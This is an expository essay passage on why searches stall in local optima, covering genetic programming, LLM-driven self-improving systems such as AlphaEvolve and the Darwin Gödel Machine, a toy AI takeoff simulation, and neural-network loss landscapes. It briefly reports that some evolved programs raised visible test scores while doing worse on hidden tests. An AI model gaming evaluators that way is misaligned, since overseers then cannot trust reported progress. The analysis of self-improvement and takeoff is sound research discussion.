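### The no-free-lunch theorem

Gingell's claim that no cure is general has an exact counterpart, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Take a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every possible way of assigning scores to designs. Each assignment f is a landscape. Let a be a search method that never tests the same design twice, and let d be a sequence of m scores that it might observe. Then the sum

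Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method a. Averaged over all landscapes, any two methods therefore do equally well on any measure that depends only on the scores they observe.

A small case shows why. If there are three designs and each can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. A method that tests all three designs gets each of the eight possible sequences of scores on exactly one landscape, whatever order it tests them in and even if it uses earlier scores to choose the next test. So, averaged over the eight landscapes, a method that always tests the most promising design next does as well as one that always tests the least promising.

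The no-free-lunch theorem depends on giving every landscape equal weight, and in almost all of them the scores are noise, so testing one design gives no information about any other. In program landscapes, by contrast, a short evaluator computes the scores, and programs that share a good sorting routine tend to share its speed. Culberson argued in *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1996) that the standard conjectures of complexity theory limit what people can claim for evolutionary algorithms much more than the no-free-lunch theorems do.

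*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much structure can shorten a search. If K programs have unrelated scores, finding a nearly best one takes a number of tests proportional to K. If each score is a weighted sum of d known features, the number is proportional to d log K. For a trillion programs and 20 features, that means about 550 tests instead of a trillion, ignoring constants that depend on noise and the accuracy required. The reduction is smaller in practice, because real programs don't come with a list of the right features and their scores are rarely simple sums. Still, the result shows that the theorem is a weak reason to expect a seed AI to get stuck. Gingell is right that no method works on every landscape, but a seed AI only needs one that works on the landscape it is searching.

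### Noticing a stall and finding a way out

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to notice that it is stuck and think its way out. To notice a stall, a program needs to do little more than count the trials since its last improvement. If flipping a single digit would improve a string of 100 binary digits, then by Rajabi and Witt's formula a search has at most a 1% chance of missing that improvement in about 1,250 trials. Ruling out every improvement that needs up to four flips with the same confidence takes about 100 million trials, and ruling out all improvements would mean checking about 10³⁰ strings. A mathematical proof can replace the checking, but few programs have one. For example, any method that sorts ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, so a program that never needs more than 22 cannot be improved on that measure.

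It can be hard to tell when a whole approach has stalled, because a search can keep finding slightly better versions of an exhausted idea. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeaEvo* that the scores of individual programs give little sign that an entire family of strategies has run out of improvements.

Some recent systems come close to what Yudkowsky described, though they work on outside problems rather than their own design. In *AdaEvolve* (Cemri and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. When recent improvement falls below a threshold in every population, Cemri and colleagues describe the search as trapped in a "conceptual local optimum", where the code is well tuned but uses the wrong algorithm. A separate model then examines the problem and the failed attempts and proposes a different strategy, such as replacing greedy selection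 with dynamic programming.

Removing this step lowered the system's scores on two test problems. One was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The system scored 2.629 with the step and 2.521 without it, and the best known score was about 2.636. On a signal-processing problem, it scored 0.718 with the step and 0.548 without it. So reasoning can sometimes move a program's search to a better region, at least in a field that its language model already knows.

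A search doesn't always keep improving, though. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, Lin, Nian and Fang (2026) ran AdaEvolve with a fairly small language model on programs that retrieve and rank documents. Progress had nearly stopped by the last quarter of the 100 rounds, when the median improvement was below 1%. They then gave the model a record of which parts of a program each edit had changed and how every measure had responded. When the search stalled, the record also compared programs with the original one, so that a line of changes that was ahead overall could be kept after a bad step. The final programs scored 7.2% higher on average on new queries, so the plain version had stopped short of what the same language model could reach. But the improved version also levelled off early, and nobody knows how much better its programs could have been.

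A stuck search also gathers the wrong evidence. Suppose all the leading programs combine a certain starting arrangement with a certain method of refinement. Chen and colleagues prove that if a search tests only programs that contain both ideas, no number of tests can show which one matters. When the search stalls, their system lists the ideas the best programs share and tells the language model to avoid them. With a budget of 200 programs on each of 11 mathematical problems, the system usually did better than the simpler search it was built on, although this step was only one of several differences between them.

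These results support Yudkowsky's view that reasoning about the search can get it out of some local optima, but they don't answer Finney. We usually learn that a system was stuck when it or someone else finds something better, and a system that hasn't found a better design can't tell whether one exists.

### Where evolution got stuck

Gingell asked why evolution didn't get stuck. Robert Bradbury replied that it is very stuck in many places. Some of his examples hold up better today than others.

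He described 98% of the genome as junk that evolution can't clear out without doing more harm than good. About that share of human DNA does not code for proteins, but some of it switches genes on and off, and some codes for useful RNA molecules. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, so much of the rest may well be dispensable. But it is a doubtful example of a local optimum, because an organism can lose a stretch of useless DNA in a single mutation without first becoming less fit. In a small population, the benefit is too slight for selection to act on, so the deletion spreads or disappears by chance.

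Bradbury also thought that organisms grow slowly because efficient transport inside cells is difficult to evolve. But cells do have active transport, in which motor proteins carry cargo along filaments, and slow growth can itself be an adaptation. His remark that evolution almost always works by adding on has held up better. Once two proteins have come to depend on each other, losing either can be fatal, even if the dependence never improved anything.

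A clearer case is the nerve that controls the voice box in mammals. One branch runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. A direct route would be shorter, but no series of small, harmless changes to the embryo seems to lead to it.

Evolution has escaped other local optima through new kinds of move. When a copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes, so mutations that would once have been fatal can be harmless. Bradbury mentioned another mechanism, a much higher mutation rate under stress. Many bacteria do mutate faster when starved or damaged, but biologists disagree about whether this evolved as a way to find new solutions or is a side effect of emergency DNA repair.

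Evolution can also cross some valleys by chance, because a slightly harmful mutation sometimes spreads. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) analyses a model of this process on a cliff landscape. For a genome of length n and a valley d changes wide, the paper's upper limit on the waiting time is well below nᵈ, but still enormous when d is large. Evolution had billions of years and huge numbers of organisms, so its successes are weak evidence of how soon a seed AI would get past a barrier.

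### A toy model in which better programs search more widely

A seed AI might search a wider region as it improved, and so reach peaks that were once too far away. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the blogger niplav, simulates this. The model represents the space of algorithms as a grid with one to eight dimensions. A method for drawing artificial mountain ranges gives each point a height, which represents the intelligence of the algorithm there. At each time step the program climbs to its best neighbour, then examines every point in a surrounding box and moves to the highest. More intelligent programs get bigger boxes. The box also grows because the program receives 0.1% more computing resources from outside at each step.

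niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, for 2,048 steps. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step, and in one run it jumped three times. One of the jumps made the program about 16 times as intelligent. In the other five runs there were no later jumps.

The late jumps depend on outside resources as well as self-improvement. Once the program has found the highest point in its box, its design stays the same and the box grows only because outside resources do. These resources increase almost eightfold over a full run. A long stall can therefore end suddenly when the box grows enough to include a higher peak. The program moves there, and its greater intelligence immediately gives it a larger box.

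The main result also depends on the assumption in niplav's code that the program can examine every point in the box in one step, even though the number of points grows with the square of its intelligence. If real programs needed more time to search a larger region, or if the number of candidates grew faster than their ability to search, the jumps could come much later or never. The artificial mountains are also gentler than a real landscape of programs, where most designs would be useless and a few extremely good. niplav listed several of these limitations in the post and later commented that they no longer endorsed it very much.

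## Evolving programs, from random mutation to changes written by language models

Genetic programming, which researchers have used since the 1980s, searches among real programs, unlike niplav's toy model. It keeps a population of programs, changes and recombines them at random, and selects those that score best. It has produced designs good enough to patent, but its runs usually stop improving. Since 2023, researchers have replaced the random changes with changes written by language models, and some of the resulting systems rewrite parts of their own code.

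### Evolving a formula

Suppose we want a program to find a formula that gives 1, 2, 5 and 10 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. One answer is x² + 1. In the form of genetic programming that the computer scientist John Koza developed around 1990, each formula is a tree. The tree for x + 1 has a plus sign at the top, with x and 1 as its two branches. A run starts with random trees built from a list of allowed parts, here x, 1, +, − and ×. The evaluator adds up how far each formula misses the four target values, so a lower total is better.

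| Formula | Values at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 6 |
| x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| (x × x) − x | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 10 |
| 1 + 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 |

Selection chooses parents partly at random but favours low errors, for example by drawing a few formulas and taking the best. Crossover then swaps a branch of one parent with a branch of another. If it swaps the x in x + 1 with the x × x in (x × x) − x, one child is (x × x) + 1, which fits perfectly. The other is x − x, which is always 0 and has an error of 18. Mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. It might turn x + 1 into x + (x × x), with an error of 4. The children form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a formula fits or time runs out. Real runs use populations of hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

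The same four formulas show how a run can fail. Selection copies x + x most often because it has the lowest error. If its copies take over before the lucky crossover happens, the population loses both the 1 and the multiplication sign, and crossover can build only sums of x. The best of these is x + x + x, with an error of 4, and the search stays there until a mutation brings back the missing parts. This loss of diversity stopped Gingell's herd of simulated organisms.

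The scores are misleading here too. The answer needs x × x, but the only formula that contains it ranks third out of four. The evaluator scores whole formulas, so it gives a poor formula no credit for a good part.

Programs also tend to grow without improving, which practitioners call bloat. The formula (x × x) + 1 + (x − x) × (x + 1) gives the same values as (x × x) + 1, because its last part is always zero. A random change to the final x + 1 does no harm, so the long formula's children are more likely to keep their parent's score. Once hardly any child improves on its parent, this protection becomes an advantage, and dead code fills the population. Each test then takes longer, and more of the changes have no effect.

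### What Koza's runs achieved

Genetic programming did best where a computer could simulate a design and score it precisely, as with electrical circuits. When Koza evolved a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, his program simulated each circuit and compared its output with the ideal at 101 frequencies. In a 2003 book, Koza and his co-authors counted 36 results that they considered competitive with human work. By their count, 21 of these infringed an existing patent or duplicated the function of one, and two were new inventions. In 2005 they received a US patent for some evolved controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a desired setting.

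These were real discoveries by blind variation and selection, in fields where engineers had worked for decades. They also required a lot of computing power. Koza used a cluster of about 1,000 processors, and he credited faster computers with much of the progress from toy problems to patents. People still chose the parts and wrote the evaluator for each problem, and a successful run did not make genetic programming itself any better at solving the next one.

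### Rewarding intermediate steps, or ignoring the goal

In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami measured how much intermediate rewards matter. They used Avida, a simulated world in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. A program gained extra time for computing certain logical functions. The hardest, EQU, checks whether two binary numbers agree in each position, and the shortest version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

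The function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. Evolution could reuse pieces of the simpler functions to build EQU in small steps rather than all at once, though no single simpler function was essential.

Even with these rewards, some mutations on the way to EQU lowered fitness. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, 111 mutated ancestors led to the first program that could compute EQU. Of these steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Two of the harmful mutations cut fitness by more than half, and one of them came immediately before EQU appeared. Undoing that mutation afterwards destroyed the new function. A hill climber that rejected every loss of fitness would have missed this route.

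In Avida, the researchers knew which simpler functions to reward. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried dropping the goal from the score. They evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. A score based on closeness to the exit rewards a robot for driving into a dead end near the exit. Their method, novelty search, scores a robot by how far it finishes from where other robots have finished. Once many robots have reached a dead end, going there again earns little. In a hard maze described in their 2011 paper, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while evolution using the distance-based score succeeded in 3.

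So ignoring the score can get a search past a dead end. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search succeeded in only about 5 runs in 100, because robots could keep finding new places outside. The space of programs is much more like the open maze, since there is always another untried, useless program. A search for novel programs would need a way to judge which kinds of novelty are worth pursuing.

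### Letting evolution improve its own operators

Ordinary genetic programming uses the same crossover and mutation operators throughout a run, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is only weakly self-improving. In his 1987 thesis, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving these operators as well. Programs that modify other programs would also compete with each other and be modified by higher-level programs, which would evolve in the same way, and so on.

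Roland Olsson, a computer scientist in Norway, took a more practical approach in the 1990s with ADATE (Automatic Design of Algorithms Through Evolution). ADATE writes programs in a simple functional language and can create its own helper functions. It searches systematically through combinations of code transformations, from simple to complex, and found recursive programs, such as sorting routines, that were difficult for Koza's method. Olsson also worked on applying evolution to the system's own methods. *Self-Improving Systems* (Olsson, 2001), a post on the technology site Slashdot, advertised a "relatively easy way" to build systems that improve themselves practically without limit.

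One reader explained that evolving the operators is appealing because good operators would match their changes to what the evaluator measures. The reader gave the example of a shower with separate hot and cold taps, where turning either tap changes both the temperature and the flow. Random adjustments would reach a comfortable shower much sooner with one control for temperature and another for flow. Other readers thought the evaluator was the main obstacle, because someone would have to write a meaningful score for every complex program.

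The amount of computation required was at least as serious a problem. To score an operator, a system must use it to evolve programs and then test them. If one run takes 10,000 tests, comparing 1,000 operators takes 10 million. Comparing 1,000 methods for finding operators in the same way would take 10 billion. Also, an operator that does well on the test problems may be no better at finding operators, which was the weak point in Perry's plan. Neither Schmidhuber's proposal nor ADATE led to a system that kept improving its own methods.

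### Changes written by a language model

A language model trained on code has learned from many examples of how people fix bugs and speed up programs. It can use the names, comments and error messages it is given, and it can change two distant parts of a program together so that they still match. Random mutation uses none of this information. In the valley-crossing formula, the model raises p, the chance that a trial includes the right change. It also removes the need to write a list of operators, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve* as hard to design by hand.

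*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the approach to Evolution through Large Models, a method by Lehman and colleagues that used language models to make intelligent mutations to programs. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used the approach to make a mathematical discovery. People wrote most of the program, and a language model repeatedly rewrote one function of up to 20 lines. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. FunSearch needed millions of samples from the language model, and a larger model gave no benefit.

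The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, applied the idea to the improver itself in the same year. It began with a short program that prompted a language model for several better versions of some code and returned the one that scored best. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the program on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved code for other tasks. With GPT-4, average performance rose over successive rounds, and the program rediscovered methods such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell. The language model's weights stayed the same in both cases, so the difference supports Minsky's idea that self-improvement can't start below a certain threshold.

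### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files of code. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that gives each candidate one or more scores. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with other programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
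3. A language model writes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, usually on easy tests first, so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database keeps several separate populations and preserves good programs of different kinds, which guards against the loss of diversity that is a problem in genetic programming. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini Flash, a fast model, proposes a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro adds depth.

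Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. Starting from simple or random constructions, it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. Unlike AM, which had fixed heuristics, AlphaEvolve could replace its search methods as the problem changed.

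AlphaEvolve also improved programs that Google uses. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one of the core routines for training Gemini 23% faster on average and cut overall training time by 1%. Finding this method took days instead of months of engineering. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on. This is a feedback loop, but a 1% saving would do little to speed up the next discovery.

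Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse when they gave the language model the same starting program every time, left background out of the prompts, or used only a small model. Allowing changes to just one function also made results worse on the one problem where they tested it. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples, compared with FunSearch's millions, and its search improved with better language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

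AlphaEvolve depends on people to set up the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using it spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In Der Spiegel's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang says more generally that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

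### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) modifies the program that makes the changes. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but the DGM tests its changes instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

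In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. A separate language model reads a record of the parent's failures and suggests one improvement. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the system gives the copy a coding test. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

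1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is its score between 0 and 1 and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 0.5 and has three children gets a weight of 0.125, while one that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.269. The system is therefore about twice as likely to choose the weaker agent, because its possibilities are less explored.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a sample from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14% to 38%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing:

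| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always starts from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and the system made almost no progress. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56, so a search that always started from the top scorer would have missed that lineage. Self-improvement also mattered, since gains levelled off quickly when the original agent made every change.

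About 51% of the DGM's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. Both rates are far better than EURISKO's, since every change to its control procedure introduced a bug. A language model has the knowledge of programming that EURISKO lacked.

The DGM's original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, and one of the DGM's improvements was to let it replace a single piece of text. In 2024, Anthropic reported 49% on SWE-bench for the same language model, using a simple hand-written agent with a tool for running commands and an editor that could replace text. The sets of tasks differ, but much of the DGM's effort seems to have gone into rediscovering what engineers already knew. One run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison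 held the number of iterations equal but not the budget.

Some improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would bring further improvement.

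### Systems that also change the improver

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tests will also be better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several related systems. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the machine's creators found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task.

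*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limit of the DGM. The DGM can't change the procedure that turns its failures into suggestions, and that procedure was written for coding. A hyperagent combines the program that does a task and the program that proposes improvements into a single program, and can edit all of it.

This made little difference in coding, where performance on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the DGM's gain. The benefit appeared on other tasks. In predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. Part of this gain was trivial, because the original agent scored zero for not giving its answer in the required format. In designing reward functions for training a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The hyperagents did about as well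 as a DGM that people had adapted to these tasks, which scored 0.59 and 0.35. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The most informative experiment tested the improver separately. Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze them, and gave each 50 attempts to produce an agent for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain in test score was 0.63, compared with 0 for the original improver. The gain was still 0.62 when they transferred only the evolved improver and started from the original task agent, but only 0.10 when they transferred just the task agent. Perry had hoped for this result, a program that gets better at making improvements and can use that ability on an unfamiliar problem.

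But the gains levelled off. In a longer experiment of 200 iterations, with the improvers free to change, the systems that began with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up progress without raising the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

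### What each system can change

Most of these systems change only scaffolding, the code around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools and working procedures. ThetaEvolve, from late 2025, runs a loop like AlphaEvolve's but also trains the language model on the results during the search. With a fairly small open model, it improved on the best known results for two problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on.

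| System | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function for an outside problem | Language model and search loop |
| STOP | The code that asks for improvements | Language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for outside problems, its prompts, and some code for training later models | Language model during a run, evaluator |
| DGM | The agent's tools and working procedures | Language model, archive rules, tests |
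| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure that proposes changes | Language model, tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| ThetaEvolve | Programs for outside problems and the language model's weights | Training method and evaluator |

AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training but did not change what the model learned. The DGM could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training is expensive. A frozen model limits what any scaffolding can achieve. A better procedure can help the model use what it knows, and search and testing can add discoveries, but the model becomes no better at reasoning about the next change.

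### Whether understanding gets a search past local optima

The robot experiment with hyperagents gives a small example of the kind of escape from a local optimum that Yudkowsky described in 1999. The evolved agents had to write a reward function that would make a robot raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is a local optimum, and the adapted DGM often got stuck there. The hyperagents almost always rewarded jumping instead, although they had trained only on making the robot walk forward.

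The DGM's results suggest that a self-improving program needs to keep an archive of earlier designs as well as understand programming, which the 1999 debate largely overlooked. The version without an archive used the same language model and still made little progress. The model's knowledge made its changes likely to work, but it couldn't reliably predict which ones would lead to further improvements. The system also had to keep designs that looked worse and return to them later, much as the successful line in Avida passed through harmful mutations.

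To study how such searches get stuck, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models on 16 problems, with 100 rounds per run. The typical run made a few large gains and then levelled off. On the mathematical problems, a typical final program was only six steps from the starting program, so most of the work had gone into branches that did not lead to it.

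The language models also often added back code that they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The models most often adjusted numerical settings. Changing a program's overall structure or using an outside code library was more likely to raise the score, but the models did so less often.

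Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, allowing only 24 tests for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. In one geometry problem, the full run had reached 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Most of these searches had therefore spent their later rounds refining an approach they already had, which a standard optimiser could do faster. Some runs on the programming problems also raised their visible scores while doing worse on hidden tests, so the evaluator did not reliably measure improvement.

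These runs were short and did not use the strongest language models of 2026, so they don't show where a better system would stop improving. They are evidence, though, that a search can get stuck in local optima even when an intelligent system proposes the changes. A model can interpret the program correctly and still add back code it deleted five rounds earlier if it has no useful record of the search.

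A system may be able to supply some of that memory itself. Without specific instructions to do so, hyperagents wrote code to track their performance across generations and to store notes on what had worked, what had gone too far and what to try next. Later versions read these notes before making changes. This is close to the reasoning about a search that Yudkowsky had in mind, and the transfer experiment suggests that it helped. His claim holds up better for a system that can remember and revisit its failures than for one that only writes good code. It is still unclear whether such a system could also improve the understanding behind its changes, because in nearly all these experiments that understanding came from a language model that people had trained.

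## What the training of neural networks shows about local minima

The language models that write these changes also came from a search. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the model's errors. This is a form of hill climbing, so researchers once expected it to end in poor local optima. This rarely happens with large networks, for reasons that apply to only some parts of a seed AI.

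### Gradient descent and an early proof of hardness

Training sums up a network's errors on a set of examples in one number, the loss. Lower is better, so a local optimum here is a local minimum. The gradient, ∇L, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent repeats the step

w ← w − η∇L(w),

which moves every weight slightly downhill. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the slopes noisy. This version is called stochastic gradient descent.

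Few of the searches described so far had anything like a gradient. Testing a billion weights one at a time would take a billion tests to find which way to move each of them. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, finds the slope for all billion weights with about as much computation as running the network three times. But the slopes describe only how the error changes near the current weights, so in principle gradient descent can settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one.

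Perceptrons avoid this problem, but a small example supports Gingell's point that they can do little. A perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it should output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. It needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and t must be at least 0 so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are off. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so any weights that work for the other cases wrongly give 1 when both inputs are on.

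Slightly larger networks can solve it, but training them can be very hard. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network in which two hidden nodes feed a third, each with a threshold like a perceptron's. They proved that deciding whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, and no one knows a fast general method for any NP-complete problem. Their proof takes another NP-complete problem, dividing items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group, and turns it into a training task. Each hidden node stands for one of the groups, so a fast way to train the network would also be a fast way to divide the items.

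The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some sets of examples are hard for any training method to fit perfectly with a network of fixed size, but not that typical sets are. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network might make the same examples easy. For one variant of their network, a perceptron can fit the same examples quickly if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, which raises the number of inputs from 100 to about 5,000, for example. Some of the difficulty therefore came from requiring a very small network.

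### Why large networks seldom get trapped

The slope is zero at a local minimum, but also at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, as at a mountain pass. A search can leave a saddle point by moving in a direction that curves down. If each of n directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them curved up, making the point a local minimum, would be 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in four for two directions and about one in 10³⁰ for 100.

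Real networks don't meet these assumptions. The curvatures all depend on the same weights and examples, so they aren't independent. They are more likely to be positive where the loss is low, and many are close to zero. Gradient descent also moves away from most saddles and towards minima, so the flat points it reaches aren't a random sample. The count gives a reason to expect far more saddles than minima, but we can't use it to estimate how often training ends at a bad minimum.

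*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) starts from a more careful result, that in random functions of many variables, a flat point with a loss far above the lowest possible is almost certain to be a saddle. Dauphin and colleagues looked for flat points in a small network trained on shrunken images. As the theory predicts, flat points with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. The curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and many were near zero, so the saddles lay on plateaus. Training slows on a plateau and can appear to have reached a local minimum when it hasn't.

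A second argument came from the physics of disordered magnets. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, showed that the loss of a simplified network has the same form as the energy of such a magnet. In large systems of this kind, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum. To derive this result, they had to treat the inputs arriving along different paths through the network as independent, although many paths carry the same input. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the 2014 paper's assumptions very strong.

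Choromanska and colleagues needed no such assumptions for their experiments, in which they trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden neurons on small images of digits. The smaller networks often ended at poor minima, while the larger ones all reached similar losses. The global minimum becomes harder to find as networks grow, but there is also less reason to look for it, because the correlation between a network's loss on its training examples and its loss on new ones fell from 0.76 for the smallest networks to 0.41 for the largest.

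Later proofs covered over-parameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their examples. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved that gradient descent brings the training loss of a two-layer network to zero if the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel. In a network this wide, no weight has to move far from its random starting value. The proof requires a width far greater than anyone uses. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) reduced the requirement to a number of weights proportional to the number of examples. But zero training loss may mean only that the network has memorised its examples. The networks that Kawaguchi and Huang trained did well on new data from a natural dataset but not from a random one.

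The minima also turned out to be less isolated than they looked. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler and colleagues (2018) found curved paths between the minima that image classifiers had reached in separate training runs, and the loss hardly rose along these paths. But *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) constructs an over-parameterised network in which no low-loss path joins some of the best solutions, and *Model Merging* (2026), a review of this research, stresses that no general theorem guarantees such paths in deep networks.

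### Traps that remain, and paths that training doesn't take

Results from 2025 and 2026 are less clear-cut. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, studied a "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher" with 17 hidden neurons. A student with 17 neurons can match the teacher exactly, but only 13% of 10,000 random starts reached an exact match. In the others, some neurons usually ended up pointing the wrong way while the rest compensated for them, so that no small change helped. With one spare neuron, 59% of starts succeeded, and with two, 99.6%. Another set of runs in the same paper gave 64% with one spare neuron and 78% with two, so the size of the benefit depends on how the training is done.

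The spare neuron works like the duplicated genes that let evolution escape some local optima. It opens a new direction, which turns the simplest kind of trap into a saddle point. But Huang and colleagues also found traps that exist only in the larger network. Extra neurons add new designs, which a new kind of move does not, and some of these designs can be local optima.

Some apparent minima are very gentle slopes. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in which two neurons become nearly identical while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training seems to have finished. Small networks often ended up in these channels, but their losses there were about as low as at ordinary minima.

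The low-loss paths between solutions also help less than they might, because ordinary training doesn't follow them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) attributes this to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. The path is like the floor of a ravine whose walls get steeper towards the middle. In a simple model, noise has the same effect as adding T ln g to the loss, where T is the strength of the noise and g the curvature of the walls. If the curvature increases tenfold, the search faces an effective barrier of 2.3T even though the floor is level. When Di Carlo and colleagues placed image classifiers partway along such a path and confined them to it, the classifiers drifted back to the ends, in one case even though the loss rose slightly.

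### Where training still stalls

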